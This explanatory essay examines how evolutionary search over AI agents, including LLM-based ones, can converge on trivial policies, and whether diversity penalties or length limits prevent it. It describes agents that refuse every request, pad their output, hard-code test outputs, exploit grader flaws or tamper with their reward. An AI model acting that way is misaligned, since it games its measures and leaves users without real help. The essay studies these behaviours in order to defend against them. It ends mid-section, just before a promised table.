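# Diversity penalties and length limits as defences against trivial policies in evolved AI agents

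## What is a trivial policy, and why does evolution find it?

Evolutionary search improves programs, robots or AI agents by making altered copies of the current candidates, scoring them, and using the higher scorers to make the next round of copies. Researchers have evolved computer programs this way since the 1980s and have recently applied the method to agents built around language models. A long-standing weakness of the method is that an agent can sometimes score well by doing almost nothing, for instance by refusing every request. Such an agent follows a *trivial policy*, and because selection keeps whatever scores well, its descendants can fill the population.

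Two defences against trivial policies have wide appeal. A *diversity penalty* lowers an agent's chance of selection when other agents behave as it does. A *length constraint* caps or penalises the size of an agent's answers, prompt or program. Either can work in one setting and fail in another, depending largely on why the trivial policy scored well.

### The evolutionary loop

Evolution needs copying, variation among the copies, and differences in how many copies each variant leaves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from people who run evolution experiments in software, explains how simply a program can meet these requirements. The program copies a data structure in memory and randomly changes some of its elements. Selection usually works through a *fitness function*, a formula that gives each candidate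 a score (its *fitness*). The scores determine which candidates reproduce. Someone who wants a legged robot to walk might score each candidate by the distance it covers before it falls.

Systems built on language models use the same basic loop. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the version shared by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code, and OpenEvolve, its open-source imitation. The system picks a parent program from a database based on its score, then puts the parent's source code, a description of the problem and some instructions for improvement into a prompt. A language model replies with an edit to the code, which is the mutation. An automatic evaluator runs and scores the edited program, which then goes into the database, where it can become a parent. The cycle repeats hundreds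 or thousands of times. Because the prompt describes the problem, the model can propose sensible edits instead of blind mutations, but the score still determines which edits survive.

This loop can evolve almost any part of an agent in place of a program. *CoEvolve* (2026) lists EvoPrompt, which evolves prompts, and FunSearch, which evolves programs, among the early examples. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) sorts the field by whether the agent's assets, architecture or model weights change. Assets are the agent's memory, skills, tools and context. Written rules also belong in this group. The architecture is chiefly the *harness*, the code that surrounds the model, builds its prompts and runs its tools. Which part evolves affects how easily anyone notices a trivial policy. Someone reading a prompt can see a line telling the agent to decline every request, but if the same habit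 is in a network's weights, they can find it only by observing what the network does.

### What counts as trivial

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. It is trivial when it ignores most of the task or the input but still scores well enough to survive selection. The score is part of the definition because a useless agent that scores zero leaves no descendants.

The simplest trivial policy is the *constant answer*. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to it in an audit of evolved *skills* (written instructions that an agent consults as it works) on a benchmark of research mathematics. Each question offers five options and asks for the strongest statement that one can prove. In 85 of the 177 questions, one option amounts to "another option is true, but a stronger result holds", and that option is always correct.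 An evolved skill steered models towards it, and the skill's whole gain came from the questions containing it. A model can answer those questions without reading the mathematics, but it still has to work through the rest, so its answer is only nearly constant.

*Refusal* is a constant answer with an excuse attached. *Inaction* means the agent does nothing at all. Lehman and colleagues' collection recounts work from 2008 in which a researcher evolved simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced a tall tower that stood still. With *padding*, the agent fills its output with useless material, which raises its score wherever longer outputs score higher. With a *hard-coded result*, the agent writes the expected output into its code instead of computing it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this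 as one way of passing unit tests. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports similar behaviour in reinforcement learning, where small models facing hard machine-learning tasks shuffled the sample submission at random and handed it in. This happened without an evolving population, so the hazard applies to optimisation in general.

Trivial policies overlap with *gaming*, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that gaming is still a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. Some policies that game the score are not trivial. In 2018 a team in Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert that completed the first level by a particular sequence of moves, set off an unknown bug, and collected nearly a million points, when the previous record was about 24,000. Trivial policies can also appear when the score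 is sound. An agent may refuse everything because the search has not yet produced anything better.

### A worked example: the support agents

Suppose a company evolves agents to answer customers' questions and scores each agent by the share of its replies that contain no error. One agent tries to answer every question and gets 60 per cent right, so its fitness is 0.6. Another tells every customer that it cannot help. It sometimes makes an error, such as naming the wrong department to call, but 90 per cent of its replies contain none, so its fitness is 0.9.

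If a population starts with 99 honest agents and one refuser, and each leaves offspring in proportion to its fitness, the ratio of refusers to honest agents grows by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 every generation. The ratio starts at 1/99, so after *t* generations it is 1.5^*t*/99. Refusers become the majority once 1.5^*t* exceeds 99, which first happens in the twelfth generation (1.5^11 ≈ 86.5 and 1.5^12 ≈ 129.7).

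| Generation | Refusers | Average fitness | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.60 | 59% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.61 | 57% |
| 8 | 21% | 0.66 | 48% |
| 12 | 57% | 0.77 | 26% |
| 16 | 87% | 0.86 | 8% |
| 20 | 97% | 0.89 | 2% |

Anyone watching average fitness would see steady progress, right up to the point where almost no customer gets an answer.

This calculation uses expected numbers. In a real population of 100, a lone refuser and its few descendants can die out early by chance. A standard branching-process estimate of that chance is about four in ten. But mutation can easily produce another refuser, because refusing takes only one line of a prompt. Many systems also favour high scorers more strongly than proportional selection does. Under the settings that Ishibashi and colleagues took from OpenEvolve, 70 per cent of parents come from the top fifth by score. If parents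 are drawn evenly within that fifth, the lone refuser among these hundred agents would be picked 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent under the proportional rule.

### Three causes

As long as no honest agent can get above 0.9, the company's problem is that its score ranks refusal above honest work. A longer or more varied search does not change that ranking. The best-known historical case involves GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by breeding altered versions of them. In experiments published in 2010, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare against, the test function gave that program and all its peers full marks. In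 another GenProg experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and the evolved repair always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. Both failures came from misranking, and Lehman and colleagues report that the experimenters got working repairs only after changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

Suppose instead that honest agents, given enough refinement, would reach 0.95. The score then ranks the best agents correctly, and refusal at 0.9 is a *local optimum*, a point where every small change lowers the score even though a better solution exists farther away. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, distinguishes between writing the wrong fitness function and writing the right one but getting a search that settles on a poor local solution. Once refusers fill the population, a newly honest agent starts at 0.6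 among rivals at 0.9, and its descendants dwindle by about a third each generation, probably dying out before they can improve. This is *premature convergence*, in which the population becomes nearly uniform before the search has reached a good solution. Ishibashi and colleagues describe it as a risk of running code evolution with a single population, and *PACEvolve* (2026) reports that runs without a good solution in the first few rounds tend to stay stuck.

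A 2003 experiment suggests how hard it can be to evolve away from a trivial policy. Researchers tested whether self-copying programs in a system called Avida could evolve an operation that checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half the populations did. In several of these, the successful lineage had passed through harmful mutations, and in two cases such mutations cut fitness by half. A search that accepted only improvements would have rejected those mutations. None of these programs followed a trivial policy, but the lineage of an honest support agent surrounded by refusers also has to survive a period of low fitness before it can do better. A diversity penalty is most likely to help here, because the honest lineage needs time to improve.

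Noisy scoring makes the problem worse because it hides small genuine gains but not large jumps. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Zeng and colleagues found that selection by test results picked the better of two candidate skills 49.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Evolution did find a large gain on their spreadsheet benchmark, where the grader read every formula as an empty cell. Writing plain values instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 percentage points, and all eight runs of one method with the smallest model found this change. After the researchers repaired the grader, writing values raised scores by about 6 points, and only 2 of 12 newly evolved skills and prompts did it. Writing values is not a trivial policy, because the agent still does the calculations, but a trivial policy is often also a single simple change that raises the score on most tasks at once.

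The remaining cause is a penalty on size or effort. If the company switches to a better score, the share of questions solved, refusal earns nothing. But if it also deducts 0.5 for every hundred words in an answer, an honest agent that solves 60 per cent of questions with 150-word answers scores −0.15, below the −0.02 of an agent that always refuses in four words. GenProg provides another example. To stop runaway computation, the experimenters limited how much processor time a program could use, and the search produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. (Lehman and colleagues do not say how these programs fared on the tests, so the anecdote shows that a limit on processor time can favour idleness but gives little evidence of how strongly.) Tierra, an artificial world that the ecologist Tom Ray built in 1990, had no fitness function, but copying a long program there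 took more processor time than copying a short one. Parasites soon evolved that had dropped their own copying code and ran their neighbours' instead.

A length constraint is also a penalty of this kind. It can remove the advantage of padding, but it can also give refusal an advantage where it had none before. In genetic programming, which evolves programs, the extreme outcome is *population collapse*, in which copies of minimal programs take over.

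These stories show that such things happen, but they are weak evidence of how often. The 2018 collection contains 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions because they were surprising. Other cases go unreported because, as Lehman points out, experimenters tend to treat a gamed fitness function as their own mistake, fix it, and leave it out of the published paper.

### Three meanings of length

"Length" can refer to an agent's answer, the prompt that instructs it, or the program it runs, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

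Early experimenters in genetic programming found that their programs grew without limit and filled with code that could be deleted without changing behaviour. This is called *bloat*. Lehman and colleagues attribute it to the damage that mutation, and the swapping of parts between two parents, usually do. In a program full of junk code, the damage is more likely to land somewhere harmless, so more of its offspring work as well as it did. An answer to a customer is not inherited, so this mechanism cannot make it longer. If answers get longer under selection, the cause must be how the score treats long answers or a side effect of some other change. Agents do inherit prompts, but a language model usually rewrites a prompt after reading it, whereas the older methods cut programs at random points, so it is unclear whether junk text gives the same protection.

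A short prompt does not guarantee an honest agent either. Zeng and colleagues examined 27 combinations of model and benchmark on which evolution had raised the score by more than 3 points. For each, they added to the original prompt only the rule that seemed most responsible for the gain. This recovered a median of 90 per cent of the gain, and the rule was typically a shortcut that exploited the grading. Most of those shortcuts would presumably fit under any length cap that left room for useful instructions. A cap might have weakened the shortcut on the mathematics benchmark, though. There the single sentence led three models to choose the give-away option on 4, 54 and 27 per cent of the questions where it was right, compared with 67, 86 and 92 per cent with the full evolved skill, which also gave a reason for the choice and repeated the instruction at the end.

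Small programs are no more trustworthy than short prompts. In 2015 Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn within their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best performers had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so these networks did well by switching between eating and not eating.

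## How does a diversity penalty change which agents survive?

A diversity penalty changes how the search chooses parents, not how the evaluator scores agents. In the support example, refusing still earns 0.9 and honest work 0.6, but the search now also penalises agents that behave like many others. A lone honest agent avoids the penalty that applies to a refuser among 99 other refusers. Whether the penalty is large enough to change which agents survive depends on its formula and on what the search counts as the same behaviour.

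### Subtracting for similarity

The simplest formula takes a charge off each agent's fitness:

adjusted fitness of agent *i* = *f*ᵢ − λ*s*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the raw fitness, *s*ᵢ is the share of the population that behaves as agent *i* does, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the experimenter sets. Researchers often write the penalty as a bonus for being different. *Inheritance-Based Diversity Measures for Explicit Convergence Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) lists such a bonus as one way to include diversity in a single fitness value. Kelly and Heywood (2014), in *Genotypic versus Behavioural Diversity for Teams of Programs*, evolved players for a robot-soccer exercise in which one side tries to keep the ball. They scored each team of programs by (1 − *p*) × fitness + *p* × novelty, where novelty is the team's average distance from all the others. If distance is one minus similarity,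 this formula ranks agents exactly as the penalty does, with λ = *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose that refusers make up a share *r* of the support agents and honest agents the rest. A refuser's adjusted fitness is 0.9 − λ*r*, and an honest agent's is 0.6 − λ(1 − *r*). The two are equal when

*r* = 0.5 + 0.15/λ

Refusers lose ground to honest agents when their share of the population is above the balance point, and gain when it is below. The balance point is 65% refusers with λ = 1 and 80% with λ = 0.5. When λ is 0.3 or less, the formula gives a share of 100% or more, which means that refusers take over. Even a lone honest agent, which incurs almost no penalty, cannot make up the fitness gap of 0.3. A very heavy penalty brings refusers close to half the population but never below it, because an honest majority would receive the larger penalty.

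The experimenter therefore has to guess the gap between trivial and honest behaviour before the search has revealed it. Kelly and Heywood set *p* by trial, at 0.4 when they compared behaviour and 0.1 when they compared genes. On the support agents' raw scores, the first setting would correspond to a λ of 0.67 and leave 27 or 28 honest agents in 100, while the second, a λ of 0.11, would leave none. (Kelly and Heywood rescaled fitness and novelty before adding them, so the conversion says nothing about their own soccer players.)

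### Dividing by the size of the crowd

Fitness sharing divides where the first method subtracts. In the ecological analogy that Horn (1997) develops, each way of making a living is a *niche* with a finite supply of food, and the supply limits how many organisms can live there. Fitness plays the part of the food. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, give the standard form:

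shared fitness of agent *i* = *f*ᵢ / Σⱼ sh(*d*ᵢⱼ)

sh(*d*) = 1 − (*d*/σ)^α if *d* is less than σ, and 0 otherwise

The distance between agents *i* and *j* is *d*ᵢⱼ. The sharing function sh turns this distance into a similarity, which is 1 for identical agents and falls to 0 at the *niche radius* σ. The exponent α controls how similarity falls with distance, and most users set it to 1, which makes the fall linear. The sum runs over the whole population, including agent *i* itself, so an agent with no neighbours keeps its full fitness and each of fifty identical agents keeps a fiftieth.

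In a population of 99 refusers and one honest agent, with the two behaviours farther apart than σ, each refuser has a shared fitness of 0.9/99, or about 0.009, and the honest agent has 0.6. If the search picks parents in proportion to shared fitness, the honest agent is 66 times as likely as any one refuser to become a parent. A group's total shared fitness doesn't depend on its size, because *n* refusers with 0.9/*n* each have 0.9 between them. The totals are therefore 0.9 for refusers and 0.6 for honest agents, so the next generation has, on average, 60 refusers and 40 honest agents. At that balance, every agent has a shared fitness of 0.015, and neither group has an advantage. The balance also tends to last. *A timing analysis of convergence to fitness sharing equilibrium* describes sharing as able to maintain several "species" for many generations under severe selection.

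Unlike subtraction, sharing works without knowledge of the fitness gap, but it does depend on the radius σ. If σ is so large that a refuser and an honest agent count as half alike, each group's members also lower the other group's fitness, and the balance moves to 80 refusers and 20 honest agents. Honest agents disappear once the similarity reaches two-thirds, which happens with the linear sharing function when σ is three times the distance between the two behaviours. Sareni and Krähenbühl call the choice of radius the method's major flaw, since setting it properly requires knowing in advance how far apart the good solutions are.

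The rule for picking parents also affects which agents survive. Many searches use tournaments, which draw two agents at random and let the higher scorer reproduce. With 61 refusers in 100, an honest agent's shared fitness is slightly higher (0.0154 against 0.0148), so it wins every tournament against a refuser, and the next generation contains about 63 honest agents. Refusers then win every tournament against an honest agent, and the population swings back. Sareni and Krähenbühl found that tournament selection failed to form stable groups on their test functions, even with a version that keeps updating the shared fitness.

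A common refinement raises raw fitness to a power before dividing it, so that the best solutions stand out more. Among the support agents, this would favour the refusers. Squaring the scores would shift the balance between refusers and honest agents from 60:40 to about 69:31, and raising them to the fourth power would shift it to about 83:17. *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* (2016) analyses a much weaker use of sharing, in which it only breaks ties between equally fit candidates. This would not help an honest agent scoring 0.6, because it never ties with a refuser scoring 0.9.

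### Protecting difference without a penalty

Subtraction and sharing are diversity penalties in the strict sense, because each lowers an agent's fitness when other agents behave like it. Several other methods encourage diversity in other ways, and papers often group them all as diversity mechanisms.

*Novelty search* drops fitness from selection altogether. It scores an agent by how far its behaviour lies from the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones:

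novelty of agent *i* = (1/*k*) × (sum of the distances to its *k* nearest neighbours)

Novelty search does not select on fitness, so there is no score from which to deduct a penalty, but agents in a crowd are still less likely to be selected. Refusal therefore loses its advantage of 0.3, but honest answering gains no lasting protection. Once the population and archive contain *k* agents that answer in the same way, another one has a novelty of zero, just like a refuser in its own crowd, and selection favours behaviours that have not yet appeared. Fitness still affects when the search ends. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes novelty search as stopping when some individual performs well enough, and the first refuser already does by the company's score.

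Diversity can also serve as a second objective beside fitness. The search then compares agents on both measures without adding them up, so there is no need to choose λ. One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one, and the search favours agents that no other dominates. *Behavioral diversity measures for Evolutionary Robotics* applies this to simulated robots that gather balls into a basket, using the number of balls and behavioural diversity as the two objectives. Suppose that 80 of 100 support agents refuse, and that diversity means average distance from the rest. Refusers then score about 0.9 on fitness and 0.2 on diversity, while honest agents score about 0.6 and 0.8, so neither kind dominates and both survive. If refusers fall to half the population or less, they are still fitter and are no worse on diversity, so they dominate the honest agents,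 which are therefore protected only while they are a minority.

*MAP-Elites* changes which agents compete with each other. In Mouret and Clune's method, the user chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their range into a grid of cells. The search generates random candidates, measures the performance and features of each, and puts each in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the best performer per cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the occupant, and measures the copy. The copy takes the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the agent already there.

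If the company used the share of questions that an agent tries to answer as its feature, refusers would compete for the lowest cell and honest agents for the highest, so their scores would never be compared. A hundred copies of the refuser would get only one place, and if only those two cells were occupied, each cell would supply half the parents. No agent's score is penalised, and even a very poor agent survives as long as it has its cell to itself. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, contrast this with the two-objective approach, which selects for good trade-offs and doesn't reward filling the regions where trade-offs are bad.

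*Islands* protect agents only by separating them. Each subpopulation selects on raw fitness and occasionally sends members to the others, so a trivial policy that takes over one island does not immediately take over the rest. This protection is temporary, because a refuser that reaches an island of honest agents can spread there as fast as it did in the original population. Islands are more useful when honest agents need only more time. For example, Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023) report in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that population-based training, in which weaker learners copy the settings and learned parameters of stronger ones, can lose "late bloomers", and that a later version adds subpopulations to increase diversity.

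A "novelty bonus" does not have to measure behaviour. *Hyperagents* (2026), which evolves agents that modify their own code, gives its bonus to agents that have produced few working children. This stops the search from returning to one parent too often. But fifty agents that always refuse would all get the full bonus if they had no children yet, even though they behave alike.

### What counts as the same behaviour

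All methods that compare behaviour need a *behaviour descriptor*, a list of measurements used to judge how similar two agents are. Early diversity methods often compared genes instead, for instance by counting the positions where two bit strings differ. Genes are easy to compare, but many different genomes can produce the same behaviour. Mouret and Clune point out that many robot blueprints, perhaps infinitely many, give the same height, weight and energy use.

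For prompts, too, similar wording is a poor guide to similar behaviour. "Decline every request" and "Politely explain that you are unable to assist" share no words but produce the same agent, while adding "never" to the first reverses it. A search that penalised similar wording would therefore give a refusing agent a better score if its prompt were rephrased. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) tracks how novel each new candidate is in searches run by language models. It compares evolved equations and heuristics by their outputs on a fixed set of inputs, but it compares prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Embeddings should recognise many paraphrases, but they still represent the instruction rather than what an agent does with it.

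In *Read, Route, Patch*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe Trident, a system that rewrites an agent's prompt, memory, settings and tool routines between attempts at a task. They argue that such rewrites often differ in wording but lead to the same actions. Trident therefore puts each candidate set-up in a series of situations from earlier attempts and records the action it proposes. It then looks for a group of candidates that propose useful actions, avoid actions that failed before, and differ from one another. It measures how much they differ by the logarithm of the determinant of a table of their similarities. For two candidates with similarity *q*, this is roughly log(1 − *q*²), which is 0 for unrelated candidates and −3.9 at a similarity of 0.99, so including near-duplicates together greatly lowers a group's score. But Trident compares features of the prompt and settings as well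 as actions, so two candidates with identical actions can still count as somewhat different.

A descriptor can be *task-specific* or *generic*. Canaan and colleagues built a task-specific one for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with a limited supply of hints. Its two features are how much an agent knows, on average, about the cards it plays and how often it gives a hint when it could. Both run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which makes a grid of 400 cells. The designers expected a zero on either feature to mean obviously degenerate play, so readers know where on the grid to look for trivial policies. The grid is only this easy to read because it has few features. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, note that the number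 of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Six features at the Hanabi resolution would need 64 million cells.

Generic descriptors record something every agent produces, such as its sequence of actions, so nobody has to decide beforehand which features matter. The *Hamming distance* between two sequences is the number of positions at which they differ. Over ten test questions, an agent that refuses all ten and one that answers eight and refuses two are 8 apart. In the robot experiments of *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics*, a generic Hamming distance worked at least as well as task-specific distances. But the distance can be large between agents that behave almost identically. If two agents alternate between the same two actions, with one a step behind the other, they differ at every position.

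Kelly and Heywood used a measure that is less sensitive to alignment. They recorded each soccer team's actions and a coarse version of what its players sensed, then compared the records by how much better they compressed together than separately. In the ball-gathering study, generic measures that agreed more closely with human judgements of which behaviours were alike did not clearly work better in the search. Doncieux and Mouret (2013), in *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances*, used several measures in one run instead of choosing one, and report that switching between them worked better than averaging them.

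A descriptor built from the score is especially suspect because it can make an agent that solves nothing look novel. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes each coding agent by a row of ones and zeros that records which test tasks it solved. It ranks potential parents by performance times the square root of novelty, where novelty is the average distance to the four most similar agents. The distance between two agents is one minus the cosine of the angle between their rows. An agent that solves nothing has a row of zeros, which this formula places at the maximum distance of 1 from every other agent, including others that solve nothing. Multiplying by performance removes the problem, because it gives such an agent a ranking score of zero.

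The penalty would not remove the support company's problem, where the test records a refusal as a success. Suppose a refuser passes nine questions out of ten and an honest agent passes six of those nine. They are 0.18 apart. Two honest agents that pass six questions each, with three in common, are 0.5 apart. By this descriptor, the refuser is closer to an honest agent than the two honest agents are to each other.

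### Five ways to refuse

The 60:40 balance under fitness sharing depends on counting all refusers as one kind. Suppose one refuser tells customers it cannot help, a second refers them to another department, a third asks them to rephrase, a fourth promises a call back and a fifth sends a link to the help page. None answers the question, and each scores 0.9. If the descriptor records the type of reply, these count as five behaviours. Each contributes its own 0.9, so honest agents have 0.6 of a total of 5 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 5.1, or about 12 per cent of the population.

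The subtractive penalty weakens more. When honest agents are rare, each form of refusal makes up a fifth of the population, so its penalty is only λ/5. The weight λ must now exceed 1.5, rather than 0.3, or the honest agents die out. Above 1.5, their share is 1/6 − 0.25/λ.

| Method | Honest share, one form of refusal | Honest share, five forms |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive penalty, λ = 1 | 35% | 0% |
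| Subtractive penalty, λ = 3 | 45% | 8% |
| Fitness sharing | 40% | 12% |
| MAP-Elites (share of parents) | 50% | 17% |

Sharing leaves room for fewer honest agents as the descriptor distinguishes more kinds of refusal. At 67 kinds, a population of 100 has room for less than one honest agent on average. A language model could write that many variations in a minute, and any descriptor that responds to wording might count each one as a separate kind.

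Anyone monitoring the search through average fitness and diversity could easily miss the loss of honest agents. With five forms of refusal instead of one, honest agents fall from 40 in 100 to 12, but average fitness rises from 0.78 to 0.86. Diversity, measured as the chance that two randomly drawn agents behave differently, also rises, from 0.48 to 0.83. *Habitats* (2026), in which a language model plans the reward functions for each new generation of agents, gives the planner separate figures for quality and diversity and tells it that high diversity with low quality means chaos. This is a sensible precaution, but it would not reveal the loss here if quality were measured by average fitness, because both figures improve.

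Sharing can also favour honest agents. If the descriptor groups all refusals together but distinguishes five kinds of honest answer, each scoring 0.6, sharing gives honest agents 3.0 out of 3.9, or 77 per cent. The ideal descriptor therefore distinguishes between ways of doing the task but not between ways of avoiding it. To build one, the designer must already have some idea of what avoiding the task looks like.

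### Choosing the final agent

Suppose the penalty has worked and 40 honest agents remain. The company wants to deploy one agent, but if it sorts the population by raw score, refusers take the top 60 places. The adjusted score, which protected the honest agents, cannot distinguish them from the refusers either, because under sharing the population settles where every agent has the same shared fitness, 0.015.

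Researchers often select agents by raw score at this stage. Weng and colleagues use novelty to choose parents, but they run the full set of software tasks only on the two agents that performed best on a smaller set. Selecting by raw score is reasonable when the tests measure real work. It is also right when refusal is only a local optimum, because honest agents that survive long enough to improve will end up with the highest raw score. When refusal earns the highest score overall, researchers need information besides the score to choose agents.

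MAP-Elites makes such information easier to use because it returns the whole grid of agents along with their features. If a company had used the share of questions attempted as a feature, it could discard the cells with the lowest shares and take the best agent from the rest. But the selection then depends on a person knowing that a support agent should attempt most questions, and that person could have put this requirement into the fitness function at the start.

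Reading transcripts also provides information, and the penalty does reduce how many someone has to read to find an honest agent. If 40 per cent of agents in a large population are honest, a reader who draws agents at random needs six draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding an honest one. If 12 per cent are honest, the reader needs 24. In the twentieth generation of the population that evolved without a penalty, the reader would need about a hundred.

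## Does behavioural diversity keep honest solutions alive when gaming pays more?

Most experiments on behavioural diversity use a score that ranks the best agents correctly but leads the search into a local optimum before it reaches them. Diversity has usually helped on such tasks. Far fewer experiments let agents score higher by cheating than by doing the task. In those, diversity has kept honest agents in the population, but only with some behaviour descriptors, and mainly on a task where cheating was harder than honest work.

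### The deceptive maze

A fitness function is *deceptive* when raising the score leads the search away from the best solution. In the standard demonstration, a small neural network steers a simulated robot through a two-dimensional maze, using six sensors that measure the distance to nearby walls and four that show the direction of the goal. The robot's fitness depends on how close it is to the goal when time runs out. Some dead ends run close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one scores higher than one partway along the real route.

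Experimenters ran each of three kinds of selection 40 times on a hard version of the maze. Selection by fitness solved it in 3 runs, no better than random selection, which solved it in 4. Novelty search, which compared robots only by where they ended up, solved it in 39. Once many robots had ended in a dead end, stopping there earned a low novelty score, while a robot that got slightly farther along the real route scored higher for reaching a new place.

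The dead end corresponds to refusal in the support example when honest agents could eventually reach 0.95. But the maze experimenters had a test that a robot in a dead end cannot pass, and the support company has no equivalent. They counted a robot as successful if it finished within five units of the goal. Novelty search therefore only had to produce a success, which the experimenters could identify with the test.

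The result also depends on the maze's outer walls. When the experimenters removed two of them, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and fitness search in 2. Robots could keep reaching new positions by wandering into empty space, without learning anything about the maze. An agent that writes text can similarly keep producing new outputs by endlessly rewording a refusal.

Genetic diversity is a poor substitute for behavioural diversity here. Lehman, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2013), in *Effective Diversity Maintenance in Deceptive Domains*, compared genetic diversity with behavioural novelty on a two-legged walking task and a maze. In the walking task, rewarding genetic diversity helped robots travel farther before they fell, but combining fitness with behavioural novelty worked best. In the maze, which was more deceptive, novelty still helped but genetic diversity did not.

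A well-filled archive also doesn't guarantee a solution. Researchers usually judge MAP-Elites and its relatives by the *QD score*, the total fitness of the agents in all occupied cells. Feiden and Garcke (2023), in *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, found that this score is a poor predictor of which configurations will solve a maze. It would be an even worse guide where gaming earns high fitness, since every successful cheat raises the score.

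### Robots and soccer players

Encouraging behavioural diversity also helps on tasks other than mazes. *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* compares the main methods for doing this on three robot tasks, each with two ways of encoding the robot's controller. Encouraging diversity substantially improved the search in every combination of task and encoding. The most efficient methods treated diversity as a second objective alongside fitness.

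A soccer experiment gives a cleaner estimate of what fitness sharing contributes. In *On Diversity, Teaming, and Hierarchical Policies*, Kelly and Heywood (2014) evolved teams of programs for a three-against-two version of the ball-keeping exercise, in which longer games are better. They ran the same system with and without sharing and report results from 12 runs. Sharing reduced a team's reward for a game if other teams had lost the ball with their players in similar positions, so it favoured teams that failed in unusual ways.

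Kelly and Heywood trained the teams on one field size and tested the best ones on that field and three others. With sharing, games lasted an average of 1.1, 2.5, 5.6 and 0.5 seconds longer. The best and worst of three earlier methods that evolved neural networks for the same exercise differed by only 1.3 seconds.

The search first built a library of ball-keeping programs with sharing on, then evolved programs that chose among them with sharing off. In additional runs with sharing on in both stages, the teams played less well and less consistently. Turning sharing off for the second stage makes sense when the score is sound, because diversity supplies a range of skills and selection on score alone then finds the best use of them. Where a trivial policy earns the highest score, turning sharing off would let that policy take over.

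None of these experiments tests whether diversity preserves honest solutions when gaming scores higher. A soccer team that keeps the ball longer really is better at keeping the ball, and a robot close to the goal at the end of the right corridor really has solved the maze. The experiments show that diversity can get a search past a local optimum, which helps against premature convergence.

### Two tasks where cheating pays

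The most direct test is Nilsen's (2021) master's thesis at the University of Oslo, *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*. *Reward tampering* is a form of gaming in which an agent changes how its reward is calculated or falsifies the information used in the calculation. Nilsen used two small grid environments from a safety test suite. In each, an agent moves one square at a time for 100 steps and collects a visible reward, which Nilsen used as its fitness. The environment also records a score, hidden from both the agents and the search, that counts only what the agent achieved at the intended task.

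In *Rocks and Diamonds*, the agent should push a diamond into a goal area. It gains 1 point for each step the diamond is there and loses 1 point per step for each rock there. Two switches in the grid reverse these signs, one for rocks and one for diamonds. An agent that flips the rock switch and then pushes the diamond and all three rocks into the goal area earns 4 points per step, while its hidden score falls by 2 per step. The visible reward can reach 300, but an honest agent can get at most 93.

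In *Tomato Watering*, the agent waters dry plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns 0.02 points per step for each plant that appears watered. One square makes every plant appear watered without watering any of them. Standing on it for the whole episode earns about 54 points. Reinforcement-learning agents trained directly on the hidden score reach only about 15.

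Nilsen ran NEAT, novelty search, novelty search with local competition, and MAP-Elites ten times each on every task, with a million evaluations per run. All four evolved neural networks using the same kinds of mutation. NEAT, a standard method for evolving neural networks, selected on fitness, with fitness sharing based on genetic similarity. Novelty search with local competition compared each agent's fitness with that of the agents whose behaviour was most similar. It and MAP-Elites are quality-diversity methods, which keep good agents of many different kinds.

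Every algorithm except NEAT ran with both a task-specific and a generic descriptor. For Rocks and Diamonds, the task-specific descriptor was the final positions of the diamond and the rocks. For Tomato Watering, it was the number of plants watered and the number of different squares visited. The generic descriptor was the agent's full sequence of 100 actions, except in MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites can't use that many dimensions, so its generic descriptor was how often the agent moved in each direction.

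### What survived

NEAT lost its honest agents in Rocks and Diamonds. The highest hidden score in its population started at a decent level and fell to 0, the score for standing still, while the average fell to about −50. Sharing fitness among genetically similar networks did not help, because networks with very different structures can tamper in the same way.

With the task-specific descriptor, both quality-diversity methods still had an agent with the maximum hidden score of 93 at the end of all ten runs, though ten successes out of ten is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent. Novelty search also found the honest solution, but some runs lost it between 600,000 and 800,000 evaluations.

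The table gives the median, over ten runs, of the highest hidden score in the final population. Nilsen does not report these medians for NEAT.

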